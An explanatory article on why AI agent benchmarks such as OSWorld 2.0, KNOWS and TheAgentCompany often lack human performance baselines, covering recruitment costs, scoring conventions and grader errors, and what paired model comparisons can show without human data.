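# Why agent benchmarks often lack human performance baselines, and what their scores can and cannot show without them

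## What a human baseline is, and how often agent benchmarks have one

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. Many benchmarks consist of questions with short answers. A newer kind tests agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by using software, tools or a computer screen. Agent tasks have become longer. The median task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, takes a person about two minutes. In its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, the median is about 1.6 hours by the makers' estimate.

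A human baseline is the measured performance of people who did not write the tasks, on the same tasks and under the same scoring as the agents. It gives readers something to compare an agent's score with. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. Others report a human figure that means something else, for instance that a colleague once finished the task, or that someone estimated how long it would take.

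### One office task, from instruction to score

One of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 is an expense claim. The user has attended a machine-learning conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotels reimbursed. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the rules are in a guideline document that lists an account code for each type of expense. The employee number is in none of these, so the agent has to open an earlier expense report to find it. In the run that *OSWorld 2.0* documents, the agent took 493 steps across five applications. It read the guideline, matched receipts to bank charges, wrote a small program to assemble three attachments, filled in five expense lines and submitted the form.

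A model acts on a computer through a harness, the software that gives it tools and passes its actions to the computer. The OSWorld 2.0 harness shows the model screenshots, allows it 500 steps and waits three seconds after each action. Such choices affect the score. When Claude Opus 4.7 could issue several tool calls in one step, it completed 18.2% of the tasks instead of 13.9%, a difference of about five tasks. On a benchmark of agent-building, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports 55.7% for Claude Opus 5 in the paper's own harness and 59.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. A human baseline similarly depends on the screen, tools and time limit people are given.

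The grader is the program, rubric or judging model that decides whether a finished task counts as correct. In OSWorld 2.0, it checks the computer's final state against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Ordinary programs do most of the checking. A judging model assesses things like whether an email suits its context, and contributes 11.53% of the total score.

The expense claim scored 0.76. The agent had made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and had left a few images out of the attachments. There are two common ways to turn such a result into a benchmark score. A partial score is the fraction of a task's requirements that the agent met. Binary completion counts a task only if the agent met every requirement. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software environments, gives the arithmetic for N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N, each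 between 0 and 1:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

The claim adds 0.76 to the first sum and nothing to the second. If every task in the benchmark ended as this one did, the agent would have a partial score of 76% and a binary completion of zero. Real results show a smaller gap. The best configuration in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 with several tool calls per step, had a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of tasks. Small scoring conventions also affect the results. *RSIAgent* counts a task as zero if its setup failed, and anyone comparing human scores with those results would have to decide whether to do the same.

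From neither number can a reader tell how people would do.

### Four kinds of evidence about people

Papers report at least four different things about people and tasks, sometimes in the same words.

A solvability check shows that someone, often the task's author, can complete a task and that the grader passes the result. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators worked through each task in full and checked whether the instructions were sufficient and whether the checkpoints captured the intended outcome. A solvability check doesn't measure a human success rate, because the final benchmark includes only tasks that someone has completed. Developers rewrite or drop tasks that cause problems during the check.

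An estimated time is someone's judgement of how long a task would take a skilled person. The 1.6 hours given for OSWorld 2.0 is an estimate of this kind, although only an appendix makes this clear. The abstract of *OSWorld 2.0* describes workflows that take "human users a median of about 1.6 hours to complete", and the appendix states that two annotators "independently timed" each task. The appendix also explains that each annotator gave a range, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* took the midpoint of each range and, where the two differed, the geometric mean of the midpoints. If the annotators gave those two example ranges for the same task, the midpoints would be 20 and 210 minutes, and the task would enter the statistics at about 65 minutes, a duration that neither annotator had proposed. The annotators had done the tasks, so their ranges are better than guesses from a task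 description, but they are not measured times. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which presents a harness for long tasks and tests it on OSWorld 2.0, nevertheless gives the 1.6 hours as a "median human completion time".

A measured time is the recorded time a person took on a task. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, logged a reaction time for each of 35,136 answers that people gave to questions about pictures. The time is harder to define for a task of several hours, because somebody has to decide whether to count breaks and reading the instructions, and what to do with people who gave up. If the median includes only finished attempts, it describes only the people who were able to finish. A recorded time also doesn't show how well a person did the task. Someone could spend two hours on the expense claim and enter the same wrong location as the agent.

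Researchers also use human completion times to measure agents. An agent's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. OSWorld 2.0 offers a related comparison between task length and success. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks with an expected time under 45 minutes and none of those above 163 minutes. The expected times come from annotators' ranges, so any error in those ranges carries over to the conclusion about task length.

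The human success rate is the share of human attempts that pass the grader, counting only people who did not write the tasks. Only this rate shows how often people succeed on the tasks that agents attempt. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of good reporting: a database expert's 92.96% success rate on BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns plain-English questions into database queries. A solvability check would not have revealed that the expert scored below 100%. Because the figure is for an expert, it does not show how often office workers in general would succeed.

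Confusing the first of these four with the last can greatly change a comparison. V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues tested people on 96 of its items and measured 60.6% in the most favourable of their four viewing conditions. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the later participants saw only a sample of the items, chose between two options and could not zoom in. But Kang and colleagues also note that the human scores published with V\* and similar benchmarks were meant only to show that the tasks were solvable. A reader who assumed that people normally score 98.95% would have misjudged any model that scored between the two figures.

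### How common baselines are

The best count for agents comes from Zhu and colleagues, who applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten well-known benchmarks in July 2025. They found limitations in the reporting of all ten, but a benchmark had to miss only one of thirteen reporting items, which cover matters as different as open code and statistical significance. Two of the items concern baselines. R.12 requires results for something other than an AI system, such as human experts. R.13 requires results for trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, which provide a minimum score for comparison, not a human baseline. According to the detailed assessments in the appendix, six benchmarks met R.12 and one met R.13.

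The checklist treats solvability separately, under an item on whether the makers had verified that tasks can be solved (T.8) and another on whether a reference solution exists that solves them automatically (T.9). Side by side, the four items give this picture:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Solvability verified (T.8) | Automatic reference solution (T.9) | Non-AI baseline (R.12) | Trivial agents (R.13) |
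|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Writes database queries | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cybench | Solves cybersecurity challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics processors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MLE-bench | Enters past machine-learning competitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OSWorld | Operates desktop software | Yes | No | Yes | No |
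| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance programming jobs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| τ-bench | Serves customers under company rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| WebArena | Operates websites | No | No | Yes | No |

All four benchmarks without a human or other non-AI baseline passed both solvability items. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, each task is a fault that programmers had already repaired, so its makers could establish solvability without asking anyone to attempt the tasks again. BIRD and WebArena, by contrast, have human results but no full verification that their tasks are solvable.

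Six in ten is probably a generous count of benchmarks with a human baseline, because the item is scored one or zero and sets no requirements for the number of participants or their qualifications, tools or time limit. MLE-bench earned its point by ranking agents against entries that people had submitted to Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Those people were often skilled, but they did not work under the same conditions as the agents. Zhu and colleagues chose popular, openly available benchmarks that leading AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025, or that had won academic awards. Some of these have short tasks, like the two-minute ones in OSWorld, where it is cheap to have people take part. Baselines could well be rarer among benchmarks with tasks of several hours, but this sample is not enough to tell. The same assessments also found serious grader faults,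 which would distort human scores as readily as agents' scores.

In a neighbouring field, Kang and colleagues did a larger and more recent count of 101 reports that introduce vision-language benchmarks, in which a model answers questions about images. A typical item takes a person seconds, but only 49 of the reports had a human baseline, and 47 of those stated an accuracy. Of all the reports, 27.7% gave a human score without the number of participants, so at most about a fifth had a human evaluation with a known sample size. One report stated a time limit for its participants and one stated the screen resolution.

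Their own experiment indicates how much such details can matter. People answered the same kinds of question about the same images with 66.9% accuracy when they glimpsed the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of twenty models beat people in the first condition and six in the second. Agent tasks have their own conditions, such as which software is permitted and how many hours are allowed. The audit's main lesson for agent benchmarks is that cost is unlikely to be the only reason baselines are missing, since half of the reports lack one even where a participant can answer dozens of items in one sitting.

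*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an older scheme, shows what a reviewer might reasonably demand. It scored 24 AI benchmarks, most of which did not test agents, against 46 criteria. On the human performance criterion, a benchmark earns 15 points if its makers state a level and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. It earns 10 points for a level without that explanation, 5 for a passing mention, and 0 if the makers neither state a level nor explain why one would not apply. A "not applicable" mark removes the criterion from the average, but it is only for tasks that a human cannot complete, so a task that a person could finish in six hours at great expense does not qualify. Reuel and colleagues gave BetterBench itself this mark, reasoning that people carry out the assessment and could not also be its subject.

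However, a benchmark maker short of money could omit a human baseline and still score well. Human performance is one of 14 equally weighted design criteria, so a benchmark with full marks on the other 13 and zero on this one would average 13.9 out of 15, far above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues regard as reasonably good.

Researchers disagree about whether the lack of a human baseline is a fault. Some argue that baselines on long tasks take too much of skilled people's time for most research groups to collect. Others argue that comparing models requires no human data, since all the models face the same tasks and the same grader. A third group holds that estimated times, expert reference work or blind comparisons of finished products can be adequate substitutes for a baseline. Critics of these substitutes reply that comparing agents with people requires measuring human performance.

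## The practical case for leaving it out: hours, money and recruitment

Some benchmark makers say they left out a human baseline partly because of its cost. KNOWS is a set of 110 office tasks in which an agent gathers information from the live web and turns it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task asks for a seven-slide presentation on the history of video games for a 7th-grade class, with a source, a citation and a credited picture for each of its five sections. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduced KNOWS without a controlled human baseline because one independent annotator per task "would cost roughly $5000 in labor alone". The appendix bases this estimate on 110 tasks at 3 hours each and $15 an hour, which comes to $4,950. That covers one attempt per task and excludes any recruitment platform's fees.

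*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar reason for the lack of a human baseline in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 tasks set in a simulated software firm. People had completed every task to confirm that it was feasible, but Xu and colleagues collected no data on how well they did. The main reason was cost, since one task can take from 10 minutes to several hours. Xu and colleagues also lacked the means "to recruit a large number of people with the relevant background". They add that the omission does not affect the evaluation of current models, but that claim is about what the scores mean and has to be judged separately from the cost.

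A careful person with ordinary office skills could attempt most KNOWS tasks, so $5,000 would have paid for at least a limited human baseline. But a baseline for TheAgentCompany requires software engineers, human resources staff and people who can fill in a corporate tax form, and money alone isn't enough to recruit them.

### What a baseline costs

A rough formula covers both cases:

Cost = (tasks × attempts per task × hours per attempt × hourly pay) + overheads

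The overheads are screening, software access, supervision and any paid attempts that the makers have to discard. For KNOWS, the part in brackets depends heavily on whom the makers hire and how often they repeat each task:

| Hourly pay | One attempt per task (330 hours) | Three attempts per task (990 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $4,950 | $14,850 |
| $75 | $24,750 | $74,250 |

The lower rate is realistic for students, since those who helped write the KNOWS graders earned $15 or $20 an hour, or course credit. The higher rate is an illustrative figure for an experienced professional. Repeated attempts are useful because a single failure could mean that the task is hard or that one participant was careless. Together, the choice of pay rate and the number of attempts change the total cost by a factor of fifteen.

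The 3-hour estimate is also uncertain. Gill and colleagues looked at the edit history of a model answer for each of the 22 seed tasks from which they derived the full set. The median editing time was 2.3 hours and the mean was 3.8. Total cost depends on the mean, so the published estimate is low by their own data. At 3.8 hours, the cheapest baseline in the table would cost $6,270 and the most expensive $94,050. Two of the seed tasks (a reference list and a product comparison) took 14.5 and 18.8 hours, or 39% of the logged time. A baseline without those two would be much cheaper but would not cover the longest work in the benchmark.

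Edit histories are only a rough measure of working time. The log registers edits about every three minutes, and Gill and colleagues counted any break of up to an hour as work. The people editing were also using the documents to debug the graders. A newcomer might be faster without the debugging, or slower because the task is unfamiliar.

Overheads are harder to estimate. Money is wasted on people who quit early, lack the skills they claimed, or let a chatbot do the work. Attempts that fail grading are still useful, because failures are part of the human success rate. If benchmark makers have to discard one attempt in five after paying for it in full, they need 25% more attempts, which raises the cost from $74,250 to about $92,800.

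Preparation can also be expensive. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on their judgement in experimental research. Before starting a task, each of its 24 experts was paid for 4 to 16 hours of reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. At the illustrative rate of $75 an hour, those 96 to 384 total hours of reading alone would cost $7,200 to $28,800.

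### How longer tasks raised the bill

A few years ago, the same formula gave very small totals. The original OSWorld had 369 tasks with a median human time of about 112 seconds, so one attempt at every task came to roughly 11 person-hours. OSWorld 2.0 has less than a third as many tasks, but their median time is about 1.6 hours, so one attempt at every task comes to roughly 170 person-hours, about 15 times the original total.

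Both totals are probably too low, because they use the published medians in place of means. In KNOWS, where both are available, a few very long tasks push the mean to 1.7 times the median. The OSWorld 2.0 figure also relies on annotators' estimates, so 170 hours is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A recent benchmark with short tasks makes a useful contrast. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested agents on 300 tasks across desktop computers, phones and the web. They also measured people who had basic software skills and had never seen the tasks, and who succeeded 77.3% of the time on average. A task took these people 201 seconds on average, going by the five platforms that Shen and colleagues timed. With the hours for one attempt at every task, the four benchmarks compare as follows:

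| Benchmark | Tasks | Time per task | Hours for one attempt at each | Pay at $15 an hour | Pay at $75 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369 | 112 seconds (median) | 11 | $170 | $860 |
| OS-Omni | 300 | 201 seconds (mean) | 17 | $250 | $1,260 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 1.6 hours (median, estimated) | 173 | $2,590 | $12,960 |
| KNOWS | 110 | 3 hours (makers' assumption) | 330 | $4,950 | $24,750 |

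Building OS-Omni took about 2,800 person-hours, so 17 hours of human attempts would have added 0.6% to the labour, which is little reason to omit a human baseline. But for benchmarks whose tasks take several hours each, human attempts would add noticeably to the labour.

### Is it too much?

KNOWS took 9 to 18 hours of expert work per task to build, or 990 to 1,980 hours in all. One human attempt at each task would have added 330 hours, or 17% to 33% more labour. The increase may have been smaller for TheAgentCompany, which Xu and colleagues report took about 3,000 person-hours to build. If its tasks take two hours on average, a guess within their stated range, one attempt at each would have added 12%.

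Running every system that Gill and colleagues tested, including two configurations each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through KNOWS once cost about $4,280. A minimal human baseline would have cost about the same, so a team that could afford the agent runs could, in principle, have afforded the baseline too.

Anthropic and OpenAI donated credits for running models, but a team can't pay participants with those. Researchers and students did much of the construction work, and some of the students worked for course credit. Outside participants would have needed cash, which may be why a group can put a thousand hours or more into building a benchmark and still regard $5,000 as out of reach.

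The cost argument is harder to make for OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.8, in its best-scoring configuration, cost about $72 per task, or about $7,800 for one run over the 108 tasks. The same money would pay people $45 an hour to attempt every task once. The main results in *OSWorld 2.0* include nine full runs, which cost about $30,000 in total at the stated costs per task, not counting further runs at other levels of reasoning effort. One human attempt per task at $75 an hour would have cost less than half as much as those nine runs.

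Agents used to be cheaper to test. The best agent in TheAgentCompany cost about $4.20 per task, or roughly $735 for the whole set, and paying professionals for hundreds of hours looks extravagant by comparison. It looks more reasonable when a single agent run costs $7,800, especially since the human attempts are paid for only once per version of the benchmark, while each new model needs its own run.

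Human attempts can also replace some of the quality control that benchmark makers already pay for. Checking twice that the OSWorld 2.0 tasks could be solved took about 350 hours of human work, assuming each attempt took the median time. Those attempts can't simply be reused as a baseline, because tasks changed in response to the annotators' findings, but the budget already covered the work.

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, investment banking and corporate law, combined the two purposes. Experts worked through 96 tasks from scratch, none of which they had written or reviewed themselves. They took 1.37 hours per task on average, or about 130 hours in total. Their work exposed minor problems with the prompt, rubric or metadata in 10% of the tasks, and the makers then applied the fixes across the rest of the benchmark. A team that values such repairs can count part of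 the cost as spending on quality control. It could also test people on only some of the tasks, as *Mind2Web 2* (2025) did with 30 of its 130.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave out a baseline in which people with general skills attempt each task once, at least for a group that can pay to run the most expensive models. It is a much stronger reason to leave out repeated attempts by professionals. A thorough baseline for KNOWS would have cost $74,250 before overheads, 17 times as much as all the agent runs.

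### Finding qualified people who have not seen the tasks

More money would not have removed TheAgentCompany's other difficulty, which is that its tasks span several professions. It has 69 tasks in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas. In one finance task, the worker must complete a section of a US tax form for research credits, using the firm's accounts and advice from a simulated finance director. An engineering task involves building a working graph database from source code. Few people could do both, so a fair baseline needs a separate group for each profession.

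Xu and colleagues had access to suitable professionals, including ten software engineers, one professional each from project management and data science, and two senior staff from human resources and administration. But because these people had helped create the tasks, none of them could serve as a participant in a human baseline. When researchers rely on the experts they can most easily reach to make a benchmark realistic, they have to find a second group for the baseline.

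The problem gets worse when a benchmark needs many skills for a short time each. In OSWorld 2.0, most of the specialist programs appear in only one or two tasks. Two tasks require KiCad, for designing circuit boards, two require 3D Slicer, for displaying and segmenting medical images, and two require MuseScore, for writing sheet music. A circuit-board designer would have perhaps three hours of paid work, and finding and vetting one could easily take longer. *OSWorld 2.0* notes that even interviewing practitioners for task ideas was expensive to scale.

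Benchmark makers could instead hire generalists and let them learn each program. Most OSWorld 2.0 tasks came from annotators who had learned the software by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying it out. A baseline from such people would be easier to collect, but it would reflect the skill of someone new to KiCad, so it would show little about whether agents can match a working designer.

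Several benchmarks have nevertheless recruited specialists in useful numbers. *APEX-Agents* found its 256 contributing experts, who had 12.9 years of experience on average, through a talent marketplace run by the company Mercor. A pool that large makes it easier to find someone who is qualified for a task and has not yet seen it. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the results of scientific experiments, used a separate group of experts from the one that built the benchmark. Nearly three quarters of them held doctorates, and each received questions from their own subfield, so that chemists, for example, would not be marked down for not knowing biology. This matching makes the results easier to interpret but leaves fewer eligible people for each question.

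*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark that tests agents on biological tasks, had the most demanding entry requirements. Participants needed a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming. Recruiters checked their résumés. Many biologists and programmers would not meet all of these requirements.

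Even when tasks require no special training, they need to be new to participants, which limits how many each person can do. The 110 tasks in KNOWS are variations on 22 seed tasks, about five each. Someone who has just made the slides on video games will be quicker at the variant that requires much the same slides on gene editing. If each participant did only one variant of each seed task, three attempts at every task would take at least 15 people working about 66 hours each. Benchmark makers could spread the same 990 hours over more people, but they would then have more screening and training to do.

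Some benchmark makers avoid recruiting participants by borrowing human results from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026) tests agents on ten interactive behavioural experiments from psychology and takes nearly all its human figures from published research. According to its appendix, a difference between agents and people could come from how the benchmark implements an experiment. In one visual recognition task, the images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would likely beat the published figure on this version, so agents look better by comparison than they should. The planned remedy is to collect human data on all ten tasks, which would require recruiting participants.

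### Software, effort and covert help

Participants also need the same software as the agents, which can require licences and specific equipment. In OS-Omni, anyone running the Windows tasks has to supply their own activation, and the macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. Benchmark makers can avoid some of these obstacles by giving participants remote access to the agents' virtual machines. Someone then has to spend many hours resetting machines, answering questions and dealing with faults, which offsets part of the saving on licences.

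Custom-built software could also inflate human completion times. Shen and colleagues wrote 18 applications, including stand-ins for shopping, banking and travel sites, because real services depend on personal accounts, payments and live data. These applications appear in 180 of the 300 tasks. Even a participant who has used online banking for years would have to get used to the new bank's layout, which could take up a noticeable part of the measured time on a three-minute task.

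Participants are harder to keep motivated on long tasks. A KNOWS task has about 25 checks on average, and missing one rules out binary completion. After three hours, a participant with no incentive to do well could easily forget a picture credit, and the low score would then reflect poor motivation more than ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how much time participants had and which resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also state how the organisers motivated participants. A poorly motivated group would set an artificially low baseline, and a model that beat it could seem more dangerous than it is.

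How people are paid also affects their effort. *ABC-Bench* allowed five hours per task and paid $200 for each one finished, which is $40 an hour for someone who uses all the time and more for someone who hurries. Payment per finished task discourages people from quitting but rewards haste, while hourly pay does roughly the reverse. A bonus for passing the grader would give people a reason to check their work, but it would make the budget larger and less predictable.

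Participants may also secretly use AI, which is a newer threat to baselines. If they hand their tasks to an agent, the baseline partly measures that agent. The temptation is greatest on tasks that agents already do well, which are also the tasks where readers most need a clean comparison. *ABC-Bench* told participants not to use AI. To check compliance, the freelance platform Upwork took screenshots as they worked, and the organisers compared submissions with AI-generated answers. Both checks have gaps, because screenshots do not show a second device, and comparing answers helps little when a task has one correct result that people and models would write the same way.

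A total ban on AI use by human participants isn't always the right rule, since many professionals now work with AI every day. *TasteVal* gave its human experts the same AI coding assistant as the systems under test, Claude Opus 4.8, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This kept AI from helping with the skill the benchmark was meant to measure, but it also meant the organisers had to enforce a finer distinction between permitted and prohibited uses.

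### Paying again when the tasks change

A human baseline describes one version of a benchmark, and long-task benchmarks change often. KNOWS relies on live websites, which can be redesigned or disappear. Gill and colleagues plan to check its web sources periodically and update or replace any task whose difficulty has changed substantially. In OSWorld 2.0, corrections to tasks, websites or code lead to a new release, and scores are comparable only within the same release, which would also be true of human scores.

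The time and money needed to update a human baseline depend on how much of the benchmark changes at once. If KNOWS replaced ten tasks, one new attempt at each would cost $450 at its makers' rates. OS-Omni is due to grow in waves of 300 tasks, and each wave would need a completely new baseline. At about three minutes per task, one attempt at every task in a wave would take 17 hours, which is manageable. But Shen and colleagues intend later waves to be harder, possibly with longer workflows. If the average task grew to an hour, one attempt at each would take 300 hours.

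Correcting a grader can be less expensive. A team that kept its participants' finished documents, or saved the final state of their computers, can often run the new grader on the old work without hiring anyone again.

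## The claim that comparisons between models do not need human data

There is a good argument that human baselines are unnecessary for one common use of benchmarks, choosing between two agents. A team making that choice wants to know which agent completes more tasks. Both agents attempt the same tasks under the same grader, so human performance seems irrelevant. This may be why TheAgentCompany states that its missing human data does not affect the evaluation of current models.

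### What cancels in a paired comparison

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same N tasks, with scores a₁ to a_N and b₁ to b_N. Then:

A's lead = [(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (a_N − b_N)] / N

This formula contains no human score, and subtracting one from each agent's score would not change the result. If people score h₁ on the first task, then (a₁ − h₁) − (b₁ − h₁) = a₁ − b₁, and the human score cancels in the same way on every other task. A would lead by the same amount even if the human baseline were badly wrong.

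*K-Bench* (2026) comes close to this position in its discussion of judges and limitations. It tested nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a service for scientific work, and used three other models as judges. The judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order (agreement was 0.955, where 1 is perfect) but disagreed about how high the scores should be. Two judges gave two models an average above 8, while the third gave no model an average that high. *K-Bench* concludes that the ranking is reproducible with different judges, but that "the absolute distance from human performance is unknown", because no scientist attempted the tasks.

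*CogArena* makes a narrower concession. It takes its human figures from earlier psychology studies and makes no claim about how agents compare with people on its own versions of the experiments. It still ranks four models, but cautions that any differences are between combinations of model and harness.

That caution applies to every paired comparison. Huang (2026) reports in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that the model o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, depending on which of four modes it ran in. A difference that large between run settings could be larger than any difference between models. Running both agents under the same settings solves this problem and requires no human participants.

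Chance also makes rankings less reliable, and a human baseline would not fix that. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. First and tenth place were only 3.6 points apart, but a gap had to be about 6.3 points for the paper's test to detect it 80% of the time. Huang compared all 45 pairs in an earlier top ten, giving each code repository equal weight and ignoring leads under two points. Only five pairs had a dependable winner, and none did after a correction for making 45 comparisons at once. More tasks or repeated runs would help reduce the effect of chance.

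So the claim holds for ranking agents on one fixed set of tasks, provided the grader is equally accurate for all of them and the gaps between their scores are larger than chance would produce. Even then, human data can help explain a result. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot study with two story episodes, looked at which options models selected. If most models pick the same wrong option, the item may be misleading, or the models may share a weakness. *WORTH Benchmark* has no human scores yet and says it cannot tell these explanations apart.

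### When the grader is harder on one agent

Graders make mistakes, and those mistakes affect a comparison differently depending on whether they fall equally on both agents. Take a grader that passes a share s of correct work and no incorrect work. An agent that truly completes 40% of tasks will have an observed score of s × 40%. If s is the same for both agents, their observed gap is s times the true gap, so it shrinks but the order stays the same. If s differs, the order can reverse:

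| | Agent A | Agent B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Observed, s = 0.75 for both | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| Observed, s = 0.75 for A and 0.95 for B | 30% | 33% | −3 points |

Here B overtakes A when A's s falls below 87.5% of B's, since 35 is 87.5% of 40. A smaller difference in s is enough to reverse the ranking when two agents' scores are closer.

A grader that also passes some incorrect work still preserves the order of two agents if it treats both alike and passes correct work more often than incorrect work. If it passes a share s of correct work and a share f of incorrect work, an agent with true success rate p has an observed score of s × p + f × (1 − p). The observed gap between the agents is then (s − f) times the true gap.

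Graders do sometimes make more errors on one model than on another. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) had six experts label 1,302 recorded runs by web agents and compared the labels with the results of the benchmarks' own rule-based graders. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%, while the rule-based grader gave GPT-4o 25.6% and Qwen2.5-VL 29.5%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 78 tasks, on which GPT-4o would be seven tasks ahead by the experts' labels and three behind by the grader's. The experts and the grader also ranked these two agents in opposite orders on WorkArena++, a benchmark of office workflows.

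For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The grader accepted only the name of the park and rejected the answer. Under such a rule, an agent that tends to answer in sentences would score lower than an equally competent agent that answers in a few words.

Automated grading nevertheless preserved most of the order. Huang reanalysed the same recorded runs for four agents, which form six pairs. The rule-based grader and a judging model, GPT-4o mini, each ordered one pair differently from the expert labels. The judging model's mistake mattered more to anyone choosing an agent, because it ranked GPT-4o first where the experts had ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering calculations, found similarly close agreement, with a correlation of 0.94 between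 its human and automated rankings of six models. It expects relative rankings to be more reliable than absolute scores.

The size of a lead is less reliable than its direction. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Qwen on 300 AgentRewardBench tasks. Claude led by 10.67 points according to the expert labels and by 0.67 according to the benchmarks' own graders. Both results put Claude first, but a team might pay more for a ten-point lead and would hardly notice a lead of less than one point.

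A change in the judge's instructions had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues asked a judging model whether each run had probably succeeded, Claude led by 8.33 points. When the same judge had to find support for success in the record, the lead fell to 1.33 points. In one task, the agent had to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen clicked the wrong row and Claude clicked the right product, but the saved record did not show where each product had been on the page. The judge passed both agents under the first instruction and neither under the second.

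Making each agent's score more accurate does not always make the comparison between agents more accurate. In one setting, the judge's scores were 6.50 points too low for Qwen and 5.83 too low for Claude. These errors nearly cancelled, so the gap between the two agents was wrong by only 0.67 points. After a separate correction for each agent, Qwen's score was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 too high. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the gap was now wrong by 6.89 points.

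All three analyses of web agents use the same recorded runs, by models that are now old, so they count as one body of evidence. But the mechanism is general, and *K-Bench* provides a newer example. Two of its three judges were also among the nine models under test. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than its usual strictness and the other judges' ratings would predict, which is about twice the gap between first and second place. GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall, although both of the other judges rated Claude Opus 5 higher.

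Would a human baseline have corrected any of these rankings? Probably not directly. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* judged the agents' work and did not attempt the tasks themselves. A baseline would reveal how often the grader passes correct work by people, who may phrase an answer differently from either agent. To correct a comparison between A and B, someone has to check A's and B's work. Wang and colleagues propose doing this for a random sample, such as 50 tasks, with an expert labelling both agents' runs on each. They then adjust the result with the judging model's scores on the full set:

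Estimated lead = experts' lead on the sample + β × (judge's lead on all tasks − judge's lead on the sample)

The weight β comes from a regression on the sampled tasks. If the sample has too many tasks that suit Claude, the judge's lead will be larger on the sample than on the whole set, and the second term will lower the estimate. A constant bias in the judge's lead cancels within the brackets. This estimate had smaller errors than one based on the 50 expert comparisons alone. Labelling 100 runs can still be slow when each run produces hours of work, but it compares the two agents more directly than 100 human attempts would.

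Grader errors can also be real but too small to settle a close ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the passing fixes from each of the top 30 agents. Dong and colleagues found that correcting for this reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise to begin with. The correction was more informative about the leading group, which shrank from 23 agents statistically tied with the leader to five.

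### Faults that human attempts might reveal

Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld were broken. When two agents are compared, a broken task that no agent can pass adds nothing to either agent's score. If all 13 were like this, a 10-point lead on the 33 working tasks would shrink to 7.2 points on all 46, so a reader would underrate both agents but still choose the better one.

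τ-bench had a more damaging fault. Some of its airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed about 35%. Both agents faced the same tasks and grader, and the paired difference was correctly calculated. It was simply a poor measure of which agent could serve an airline's customers.

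Human attempts would probably have exposed the OSWorld fault. If a participant had visibly done what a Chrome task required and still been marked as failing, the makers would have had a reason to inspect the grader. But human attempts would have been a poor way to find the fault in τ-bench, since a competent person who refused an impossible request would pass, and nothing would look wrong. A program that does nothing reveals that fault in one short run.

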